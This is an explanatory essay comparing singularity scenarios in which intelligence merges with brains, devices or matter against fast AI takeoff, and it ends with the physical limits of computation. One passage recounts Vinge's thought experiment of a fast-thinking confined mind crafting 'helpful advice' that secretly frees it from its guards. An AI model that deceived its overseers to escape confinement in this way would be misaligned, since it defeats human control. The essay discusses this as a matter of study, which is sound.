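# Singularity scenarios in which intelligence and matter merge, and how they differ from AI takeoff

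## What a merger of intelligence and matter means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast or so deeply that earlier expectations about human life no longer hold. Writers disagree about what would cause it, and even more about what would follow. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". This would be the last of six stages in a history of information that begins with atoms.

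Taken literally, this is hard to make sense of, because a rock has no mind to improve. Kurzweil had explained the adjective three years earlier, in a talk titled *The Intelligent Universe* (2002). In his usage, matter is dumb as long as fairly simple mechanical processes control it. One of his examples is an asteroid on course for Earth, which a future civilisation would detect and destroy. Intelligence would then determine what happens to the asteroid, but a "merger" requires something more, since the asteroid itself would not have become intelligent.

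In a merger scenario, intelligence joins with human brains, with the devices around people, or with matter in general. These are quite different physical changes, but the literature describes them all in terms of merging and waking up.

### Brains, devices and rock

In a human-machine merger, biological minds join with computing hardware and software. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter describes billions of nanobots, robots a few millionths of a meter across, in the brain's capillaries. They interact with the neurons, which stay in place. He treats the biological part of a person's intelligence as fixed and expects the artificial part to at least double every year, so eventually nearly all of the person's thinking would run on machinery.

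Much milder versions involve intelligence amplification, a term the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used for any gain in human intellectual ability that comes from tools, networks or implants. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he counted a PhD with a good computer workstation as an early case, although nothing inside the person's skull has changed. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), a set of notes for a talk, he paraphrased the novelist David Brin's idea of a computerised "neo-neocortex" that supplies processing power while the organic brain still supplies desires and goals.

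Embedded intelligence is intelligence spread through networked devices in the environment. Vinge called the extreme form "Digital Gaia": sensors, processors and effectors (parts that act on their surroundings) everywhere, some free-standing and some inside people and their belongings. A bridge, for example, might have a tiny circuit in every bolt. The circuits would measure strain, exchange readings with trucks on the roadway and gauges in the river, and adjust the traffic. The bridge would still be made of steel, and the electronics would add very little to its mass. Any intelligence would be in the network, since a single bolt would hold almost no information. Vinge's notes for his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* describe the prospect as "The physical world awakes". In a later article, as Gizmodo summarised it, he required a network of embedded microprocessors effective enough to count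 as a superhuman being. That standard depends on the network's performance rather than the number of microprocessors.

Matter conversion goes further, because it rebuilds ordinary matter into computing hardware. For example, machines could take apart an entire rocky asteroid, sort its elements, and make processors, memory, solar collectors and radiators out of them. The theoretical end product is computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. Kurzweil says such growth can go "in", by using finer and finer structures of matter for each computation, or "out", by using more matter. He speaks of saturation when both have gone about as far as physics allows within some region.

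Only this last form uses up large amounts of the world, a worry Kurzweil addresses in a dialogue at the end of the 2005 chapter. A fictional woman named Molly fears that, as a biological creature, she will be an inefficient use of precious matter and energy. Kurzweil, speaking as himself, replies that the whole biosphere amounts to less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so leaving it alone would mean giving up almost nothing. The arithmetic may be right, but whether the future owners of the hardware would accept even that small loss depends on their aims.

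These forms overlap. Kurzweil describes "foglets", nanobots that link together to imitate any physical object. A chair made of foglets would be both furniture and a computer network. Vinge mentions a novel by Karl Schroeder, *The Sunless Countries*, in which dust motes are so capable that they evolve an aircraft on request. Embedding becomes conversion once the devices replace the material they were embedded in. Kurzweil's own forecast passes from brains to the cosmos in this way. However, evidence for one form does not easily support another. There is no reason to think that machines can rebuild an asteroid because a brain implant succeeds, or that anyone will want a chip in the brain because every lamp post has cheap sensors.

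### Good's argument, and what "takeoff" adds

A different line of thought starts from machine design and has no need of nanobots. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
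2. Designing machines is one of those activities. The machine is therefore better at it than its human designers, and can design a machine better than any that they could, which includes itself.
3. The second machine can do the same for a third, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage, but Kurzweil's chapter omits it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

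Good's argument has other conditions. The philosopher David Chalmers, who reconstructed it in *The Singularity* (2010), notes that the sequence continues only if each machine in turn does what it is capable of. War, deliberate prevention or simple unwillingness could stop it. The argument also takes for granted that intelligence is a real property, and that one system can have more of it than another. And a sequence can rise at every step without rising far. The numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reach 2. An explosion therefore also requires that the improvements do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, which Good's three steps do not establish.

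The process leads to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every field. By the standard Chalmers suggests, it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone would probably not be enough. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

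Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it mainly by its speed. The online primer *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the average human level, which leaves time to test systems and build institutions. Vinge wondered in 1993 what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. Later, answering critics in an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson put together, he still expected a very fast transition, but he hoped for a slow one, a "soft takeoff", which he thought would be much safer.

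Takeoff describes how fast capability rises, while merger describes where intelligence resides and how much matter and energy it uses. Either can occur without the other. A program in an existing data centre could go from human level to superintelligence over a weekend while nothing outside the building changed, which would be a very hard takeoff with no merger. A merger could also happen without a takeoff, if people spent three centuries filling their roads, walls and bodies with processors and no machine ever designed a better successor.

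Using the word "singularity" for both takeoff and merger obscures the difference between them. For Chalmers, its core sense is Good's recursive loop, which is a takeoff. Vinge meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any route, and in 1993 he listed four: computers that "awake", large networks together with their users, intimate human-computer interfaces, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Kurzweil's account includes both takeoff and merger, with machines redesigning themselves in an ever faster cycle and the resulting civilisation spreading into matter.

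### Operations, powers of ten and two kinds of growth

Claims about merger need physical units. Mass is measured in kilograms and power in watts, or joules of energy per second. Computing is usually measured in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step such as an addition. Kurzweil's term "calculations per second" means much the same thing. Because the numbers are so large, authors write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each additional power, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.

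That number is Kurzweil's 2002 estimate for all human brains, in calculations per second. Divided among the roughly six billion people then alive, it comes to a little over 10^16 per brain. He granted that the figure was debatable, and earlier estimates of the brain's computing power had differed widely. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, some participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of a brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, in which case Vinge thought the hardware might fall short by as many as ten orders of magnitude.

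How much a disagreement of seven orders of magnitude matters depends on the doubling time, the period in which a quantity doubles. A quantity that starts at N and has a doubling time of d reaches N × 2^(t/d) after time t. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so Kurzweil's estimate that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold per decade implies a doubling time of about a year at most. With one doubling per year, an error of seven orders of magnitude about the brain would shift a predicted date by about 23 years, as long as the doubling continues.

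Exponential growth is also easy to underestimate in its early stages. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the covered area by 128, which is enough to take it from just under 1 percent to the whole lake.

Growth of this kind, 2^t for short, is exponential. It becomes very steep but is finite at every moment. Another kind reaches infinity at a definite date, T. The simplest example is 1/(T − t). Here every doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the time before T. The two compare as follows when T is 10.

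| Time t | 2^t | 1/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 100 |
| 9.9999 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no value |

For most of the period, the curve 1/(T − t) looks less dramatic than the exponential. The two differ because an exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, whereas 1/(T − t) grows at a rate equal to the square of its size.

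Chalmers gives an example in which machine intelligence behaves like the second curve. Each generation of machines needs two years of its own subjective time to build the next, which is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first step takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 4, so infinitely many generations would pass within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out. The fiftieth generation, for example, would have about a tenth of a microsecond to design and build its successor, and light travels only about 34 metres in that time. He concludes only that such a process might push speed and intelligence toward their physical limits, which may be far above the human level.

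Neither Kurzweil nor Vinge claims a true infinity. Kurzweil uses the curve 1/x to explain where the word singularity comes from, then adds that actual growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". He claims "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This is faster than 2^t but still finite at every date. Vinge conceded that the suggestion that something becomes infinite is probably the name's greatest weakness.

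### Computing, intelligence and consciousness

Operations per second measure computation, not intelligence. A planet-sized computer that did nothing but add one to a counter would perform an enormous number of operations without being intelligent. It could even meet Kurzweil's definition of saturation, since he defines saturating matter as using it for computation to an optimal degree. Yet in the same passage he writes of saturating matter with "our human-machine intelligence", as though computation brought intelligence with it. Elsewhere in the chapter he is more careful, and calls brain size and computer capacity "enabling factors" for intelligence, neither of them the sole determinant.

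Hardware embedded in matter would also need software to be intelligent. Mike Treder argued in *Vinge's Singularity* (2008) that if factories could pack a supercomputer into a grain of sand and network millions of the grains, there would be enough hardware for a brute-force attempt at superintelligence, but what to run on it and how intelligence arises in a human body would remain open questions. Vinge imagined a world in which they stay open. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best achievable effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Because the logarithm of 2^t grows linearly with t, exponential progress in chips would produce slow, steady progress in what the chips can do. Vinge did not claim that the principle is true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness" quantitatively. Still, it shows that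 forecasts based on operations per second depend heavily on an unstated assumption about software.

Consciousness, or having experiences, is a separate matter. Chalmers keeps it out of his argument by defining intelligence as behaviour and dispositions to behave. He does so because philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block hold that a machine could duplicate everything a person does and still lack understanding or experience. Chalmers thinks that a system that also copied the brain's internal computational structure would have the important mental features too. His argument does not depend on this view, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

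Merger texts often blur the line between intelligence and consciousness. Kurzweil titles the final epoch "The Universe Wakes Up", and Vinge describes computers, networks and artifacts as waking. The word suggests an inner life, but the number of processors is no evidence of one. Vinge himself had doubts about this. In his replies to critics, he considered a superhuman being whose self-aware part is no deeper than a human's, with vast unconscious machinery beneath it that does the correlating and creating. Nearly all of that being's added intelligence would come without added awareness.

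## From Bernal to Vinge, 1929 to 2008

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal described a merger of human brains with machines before anyone had built an electronic computer. Bernal, a young Cambridge scientist, began with physiology. He called a civilised worker's limbs parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in food while the brain does the important work. He imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons could keep the brain alive with fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog. Since nerve impulses are electrical, the surgeons could connect the nerves to apparatus that sends and receives messages.

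The transformed person would be a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside it. He would see through periscopes, telescopes and television equipment, and handle things with appendages like a crustacean's. Many of his organs would be far away and would belong to whoever was using them at the time. Bernal asked readers to take the surgical details as a fable.

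Bernal reasoned that if surgeons can join a nerve to a machine, they can also join it to another person's brain cells, by wire or by radio. Permanently linked brains would function as one organism. Older members would die and new ones would replace them, but the memories of the dead would pass into a common stock. Each member would keep some individuality, because the connections within a brain would be denser than those between brains. Bernal expected these links to weaken the ego for the first time. He did not know whether the compound minds would merge into one or develop separately and come into conflict, but he thought the distances in space favoured the second outcome.

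Bernal also came close to the idea of matter conversion. He expected chemists to design materials molecule by molecule and space colonists to turn the stars into efficient heat engines. He wanted the stars for their energy and did not suggest that they would compute. He also expected synthetic living material to gradually take over memory and reflexes from the organic brain. No machine in his scheme designs a better machine, so the merger happens without a takeoff and only as fast as surgery and biochemistry allow. Bernal gave it, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

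The Soviet geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin both used the word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, for a sphere of human thought that develops out of the biosphere. Vernadsky meant mainly that human reason and labour had become a geological force that alters rivers, soils and the air but does not make them intelligent. Teilhard expected human minds to draw together and converge in what he called the Omega Point. He described a merger of people with one another, in which technology plays only a supporting role. Vinge later mentioned Teilhard's idea among the models of superintelligence that Brin had raised in their exchange.

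Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983) combines a takeoff with a merger of intelligence and living tissue. A researcher alters some of his own white blood cells so that they can think, and injects himself with them. They rebuild him and then spread to other people. Vinge cited the story in 1993 for its speed, because the major changes take a matter of hours. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he gave it as the example of a hard takeoff, which he defined as a transition that might last less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors.

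### Vinge's argument from hardware

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge quoted this passage but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected more new technology than people would ever properly absorb.

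Vinge had been writing about such minds since 1966, when he published a story in which experimenters raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. He first used "singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence in 1982, on a conference panel, according to Andy Ross's abridgement of *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He followed with a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and set out the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

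Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intellect and took their number as a reason for confidence. But by his own account, all except biology depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay three of them at once.

Vinge based his dates on the hardware trend. Computer performance had improved steadily for decades, and he thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before machines matched the brain's raw power. Most participants in the 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge had little doubt that once a machine equalled a person, a better one would soon follow. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions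 for thirty years.

The later date, 2030, does not fit well with the rest of Vinge's argument. He expected the software to require many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. In Moravec's range, hardware might not even match the brain until 2032, so 2030 is a safe limit only if one trusts the earlier part of that range.

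He also considered how the prediction might fail. If single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Machines would become very powerful, but their progress would level off in the early 2000s.

Vinge based his argument for the speed of the change on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try out each variation in the world. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans behind as humans left the other animals. In a 2008 passage that Gizmodo quoted, he added that malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already shown what fast code can do. This is weaker evidence, because a worm copies itself without becoming more capable.

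In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the reliance on trends and rejected the story that begins with exponential growth and ends with superintelligent organisms and direct communication between minds. In an article in the same issue, as Ross condensed it, Vinge granted that using trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment. He claimed only that the trends in hardware and in the complexity of life raise the possibility of a singularity. Yet he also stood by his forecast of 2030, barring a catastrophe.

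### What a fast dog lacks

Vinge introduced weak and strong superhumanity while disagreeing with Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology. Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. One day outside would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge called this kind of fast-thinking mind weakly superhuman and guessed that it would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of experience at that rate.

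Speed would help the dog in Vinge's example much less. At the prisoner's rate, its thousand years would pass in less than nine hours. Vinge said the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in its organisation as well as its speed. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, and complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

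The dog example may not apply to humans. Robin Hanson argued that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. If so, humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and a thousand extra years would do far more for a human mind than for a dog's. Vinge replied that he intuitively disagreed but had no decisive counterargument.

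### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge considered intelligence amplification (IA) a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so an engineer who adds to an existing mind does not have to discover what a mind is and then build all of it. As a conjectural precedent, he cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline form of life. The biologist Lynn Margulis had likewise argued that cooperation between organisms is a driving force in evolution.

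An ordinary computer science department could have taken on most of the projects he proposed. He wanted chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a program. He also wanted decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and local networks that turn a group of colleagues into a "combination organism". He thought work on the worldwide Internet was advancing fastest, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits that remark.

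Organisers have since held chess tournaments for teams of humans and programs, and for some years a good team could beat a program playing alone. The programs then became so strong that a human partner now adds little. More generally, Vinge noted in 2010 that the human side of a network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow. Amplification may therefore reach its limit sooner than AI, even if it is easier to begin.

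Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI, since people would take part in the change themselves, but in 1993 he concluded only that it might give them more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression, which a machine built from scratch might lack, and that even an Internet that wakes up together with all of humanity can look like a nightmare.

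In 2005 Vinge still took the point about aggression seriously, but he was more willing to recommend amplification because it might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached and exercise some thought and control. Since nobody can ban secret military work on it, he wanted much more public research, with benefits for as many people as possible. He reasoned that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. These arguments support gradual and widely shared amplification, but they offer no protection if one group gets far ahead.

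### Artifacts that wake and egos that merge

Embedded devices play only a small part in Vinge's 1993 essay, which does not yet treat them as a separate route. Describing the moment of transition, he wrote that if everyday objects were full of networked processors by then, people might feel that all their artifacts "had suddenly wakened".

By 2005 Vinge was treating networked devices as a separate route to the Singularity. At the Accelerating Change conference that year, he asked what would happen if "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning large numbers of small networked devices, were aggressively successful. A few months earlier he had told an audience at USENIX, a computing conference, that reality should be its own database. Every object would be able to report what and where it is, and to communicate with nearby objects and, through them, with the rest of the world. A warehouse manager,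 for example, could query the goods directly instead of keeping a central stock list. Vinge also warned that if nearly every product depends on semiconductor parts, and many of those parts are alike, one kind of failure or attack could stop them all.

This idea became Digital Gaia, the fifth scenario in Vinge's *IEEE Spectrum* article *Signs of the Singularity* (2008). In Ross's abridgement, Vinge expects some combination of the five. He thought that if humanity and its networks together became superhuman, people might still argue about whether anything had happened. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would be so strange, and its intelligence would be nothing like a human one.

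The same issue includes a milder version of this merger. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, wants to make physical things programmable, as computers are. He remarked that it makes no difference whether computers merge with reality or reality merges with computers, since either way the boundary between bits and atoms disappears. Such programmable matter could exist without superhuman intellect.

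Vinge also described minds that merge with one another. He expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than those of human speech and writing. He asked what would happen "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He called these features essential to strong superhumanity. They do not depend on any one route to it. For example, two programs could merge inside a single computer without any change to brains, devices or rock.

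In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to critics, Vinge looked for precedents in bacteria and business corporations. Very different bacteria exchange genes, so a solution that loses in one place can survive in another. Corporations grow and shrink, and the knowledge of the losers often outlasts them. He imagined a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which could combine into a very large mind to solve a complex problem. That mind could later split into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for work that requires mobility or where connections are poor.

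Bernal had used much the same test of where one mind ends and another begins. He relied on the density of connections, and Vinge suggested bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data. Engineers can measure both, but neither writer showed that enough bandwidth would turn two minds into one. Two programs joined by a very fast link can still have separate memories and conflicting goals.

### Which routes are mergers

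The table below sorts Vinge's routes by what has to join with what. A "jump" in the table means the arrival of a superhuman intellect.

| Route | What joins | Merger, jump or both |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing; the intellect is in a computer | Jump |
| Biology | Nothing; the brain itself improves | Jump |
| Human-computer interfaces | A brain and a computer | Merger; both, if the pair surpasses human intellect |
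| Networks with their users | Many people and many machines | Merger; both, if the whole surpasses human intellect |
| Digital Gaia | Networked devices throughout the environment | Merger; both, if the network surpasses human intellect |

The last three routes include a merger whether or not the condition in the right-hand column holds, but they lead to Vinge's singularity only if it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity either. Vinge agreed, because he thought the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. Matter conversion is not one of Vinge's routes, and by this reasoning it would be more likely to follow superhuman intellect than to cause it.

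In his contribution to the 2008 issue, which Ross also condensed, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that people would merge with their robots before a stand-alone superhuman intelligence appeared, so the singularity would be a period rather than an event. He saw no reason to fear the machines, because people would adopt the same technologies in their own heads and bodies and stay a step ahead. This works only if engineers can fit each improvement into a human body about as quickly as into a machine, which is far from obvious because machines need no surgery or healing time.

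### Can anyone know what lies beyond?

Vinge's 1993 essay made several claims about what would follow the singularity, although he told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, that things beyond it are "completely unknowable". He wrote in the essay that there would still be work for minds of about human ability, for instance in the lower functions of larger minds. A mind that wanted to live forever would have to keep growing, since one of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He also made the claims about merging egos and, in 1996, predicted that competition would often leave the losers as participants.

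If the future beyond the singularity were completely unknowable, there would be no basis for these scenarios. Hanson complained that the word "singularity" had stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge replied by defending a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong version, that the future would be completely unknowable, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

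The milder claim is much easier to accept. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, or he could play it himself, but he can predict that the grandmaster will win. Likewise, people might not foresee what a superhuman engineer will build and still know that it will need energy and that no signal inside it will travel faster than light. Vinge's remarks about bandwidth are also about general structure, although they are less well supported than the laws of physics. He acknowledged that several of his points about superhuman minds assume they resemble distributed computer systems.

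### Dates and signs in late 2026

As of October 2026, Vinge has been right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and his later date, 2030, is still four years away. In the abstract of the 1993 paper, he set a shorter limit, writing that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by March 2023. Whether the means existed by then is debatable, but superhuman intelligence did not. AI systems now outdo nearly everyone at some tasks in mathematics and programming, but they have not met Vinge's 2010 standard of surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

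His best prediction was about how programmers would build very large systems. In the late 1990s he suggested watching their methods for signs of a singularity. He would bet against one if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but thought one was probably coming if they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches. In that case, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. In 2005 he wrote of programming as training or teaching. Developers of the leading AI systems now do train large neural networks on data, and they often cannot tell from the code what a system will do. His timing was also good, since neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012. The change of method removed one obstacle he had feared, but it does not show that a runaway has begun.

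The economic signs are less clear. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors. Automation has reached skilled work such as programming, but persistent unemployment of that kind has not appeared across whole economies. He also thought the most effective research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. AI companies have moved some way toward this by giving their own systems much of the programming and part of the research, though people still set the priorities.

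Vinge's ranking of the routes has held up worst. He expected AI to be the harder route, but it has advanced furthest. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems to extend their own abilities, which counts as amplification in Vinge's broad sense, but AI came first and made this possible. Embedded processors are also everywhere, as he expected. But in Digital Gaia the intelligence would arise among the devices themselves, whereas a smart speaker usually sends questions to a data centre and plays back the reply.

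## How much computing matter can do: the physics, 1961 to today

The same laws of physics limit how much a smart speaker, a data centre or a converted asteroid can compute. Between 1961 and 1998, physicists derived limits on how little heat a computer can give off, how fast it can operate and how much information it can hold. These limits apply to any design, including those not yet invented.

### Heat, speed and memory

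In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases information. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 0. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. But the basic laws of physics are one-to-one. In a closed system, each state comes from exactly one earlier state, so the information must have gone somewhere. If it has not moved to another part of the memory, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat per erased bit is

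kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Michael Frank, an engineer who designs low-power processors, calculated what it means for an ordinary machine in *The Physical Limits of Computing* (2002). A 100-watt computer that releases its heat at room temperature can perform at most 3.5 × 10^22 irreversible bit operations per second.

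The limit also has experimental support. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues trapped a microscopic bead with a laser so that it could sit in either of two positions, which made it a one-bit memory. When they erased the bit slowly, the heat released approached kT ln 2.

The speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time of

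t = h / 4E

to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10^33 changes per second. The computer only has to contain this energy and need not lose any of it, whereas Landauer's formula concerns energy that leaves as heat. Adding processors does not get around the limit. If a designer divides the same energy among a thousand logic gates, each gate runs a thousand times more slowly.

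Frank points out that only the energy actively involved in the computation should count. An electron one electronvolt above its lowest state, a realistic energy for electronics, could change state about 10^15 times per second, roughly a million times faster than the processors of 2002.

Jacob Bekenstein's limit of 1981 concerns information. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

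2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Black holes are the only known objects that reach the bound. In Frank's example, a machine with a radius of one metre that reached it would be a black hole with roughly the mass of Saturn.

Frank used a much lower figure for storage that people could read back. He said he would be surprised if anyone exceeded ten bits per cubic ångström (about the volume of a hydrogen atom) within a hundred years. Even one bit per cubic ångström would put 10^24 bits, or about 100 billion terabytes, into a cubic centimetre.

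### One kilogram at the limits

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, August 2000) applies these ideas to an "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. Lloyd first assumed that all of its mass is available as energy. By E = mc², one kilogram corresponds to 9.0 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. With that energy, the Margolus-Levitin formula gives 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

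An earlier version of the paper, *Physical limits to computation* (Lloyd 1999), gives half that number because it uses the time a system needs for each step through a long sequence of distinguishable states, which is twice the minimum for a single flip. In the published paper, Lloyd counts simple operations, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and notes that more complicated ones run at half the speed.

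To find the memory, Lloyd counted the states that the kilogram could be in. He estimated this by treating the contents of the litre as pure light in thermal equilibrium. For light in a volume V, the energy is

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / (15ħ³c³)

Setting E = mc² gives a temperature T of 5.87 × 10^8 K. The entropy, which measures the number of possible states, is 4E/3T. Dividing it by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits, each of which can flip about 10^19 times per second. The computer would look like a thermonuclear explosion, but its exact state would follow the program at every moment.

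In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, a talk for the website Edge, Lloyd (2001) conceded that the machine has "some relatively severe packaging problems" and could destroy Boston when someone first switched it on. Ordinary laptops avoid this danger because nearly all their energy is locked up as mass, which is also one reason they are so slow. The other reason is that they use billions of electrons to store a single bit, which makes them reliable and possible to manufacture.

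Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times per second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. This figure is a far better guide to what converted matter might do, because reaching it does not require controlling a fireball. Frank similarly objects to storing data in radiation, because it seems impossible to hold a field in a definite state without a stable structure around it.

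Even the cooler machine would be limited by slow input and output. Reading a memory of 10^23 bits through a single connection at 10^12 bits per second would take more than 3,000 years. Lloyd calculated that if computing power kept doubling regularly under Moore's law, it would reach the level of the ultimate laptop in about 250 more years, but he thought the law was highly unlikely to hold that long. Kurzweil nevertheless uses limits of this kind as the end point of his forecast.

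Distant parts of the laptop would also have to work separately for most of the calculation, because light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, and each bit could flip billions of times in that period. Compressing the machine would shorten the delay. In the extreme case it would become a black hole about 10^-27 metres in radius, in which a signal could get around in about the time one bit takes to flip. Its memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 terabytes, and it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. It could be a computer only if information gets out of black holes, which most physicists now suspect it does, according to *Black Hole Computers*.

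### From programmable matter to computers around stars

Research on computing materials began with much more modest aims. In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, then both at MIT, described "programmable matter", a three-dimensional medium made of many small, identical processors. Each would exchange data with its neighbours, and users could enlarge the medium by adding more processors. Toffoli and Margolus wanted to use it to simulate physical systems, such as a flowing liquid, in which each small region mainly affects the regions next to it. The term "computronium" came into use in connection with this work and only later came to mean the best possible computing material.

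Other writers then asked what a planet's or a star's worth of such material could do. In 1999, Anders Sandberg examined planet-sized computers, or "Jupiter brains", and considered their energy supply, cooling, storage and internal delays. A light signal takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth's diameter and nearly half a second to cross Jupiter's. Cooling is also harder for a large solid computer. If its radius doubles, it has eight times as much hardware but only four times as much surface to radiate heat. Beyond some size, the designer has to run the hardware more slowly, leave gaps for cooling or spread it out.

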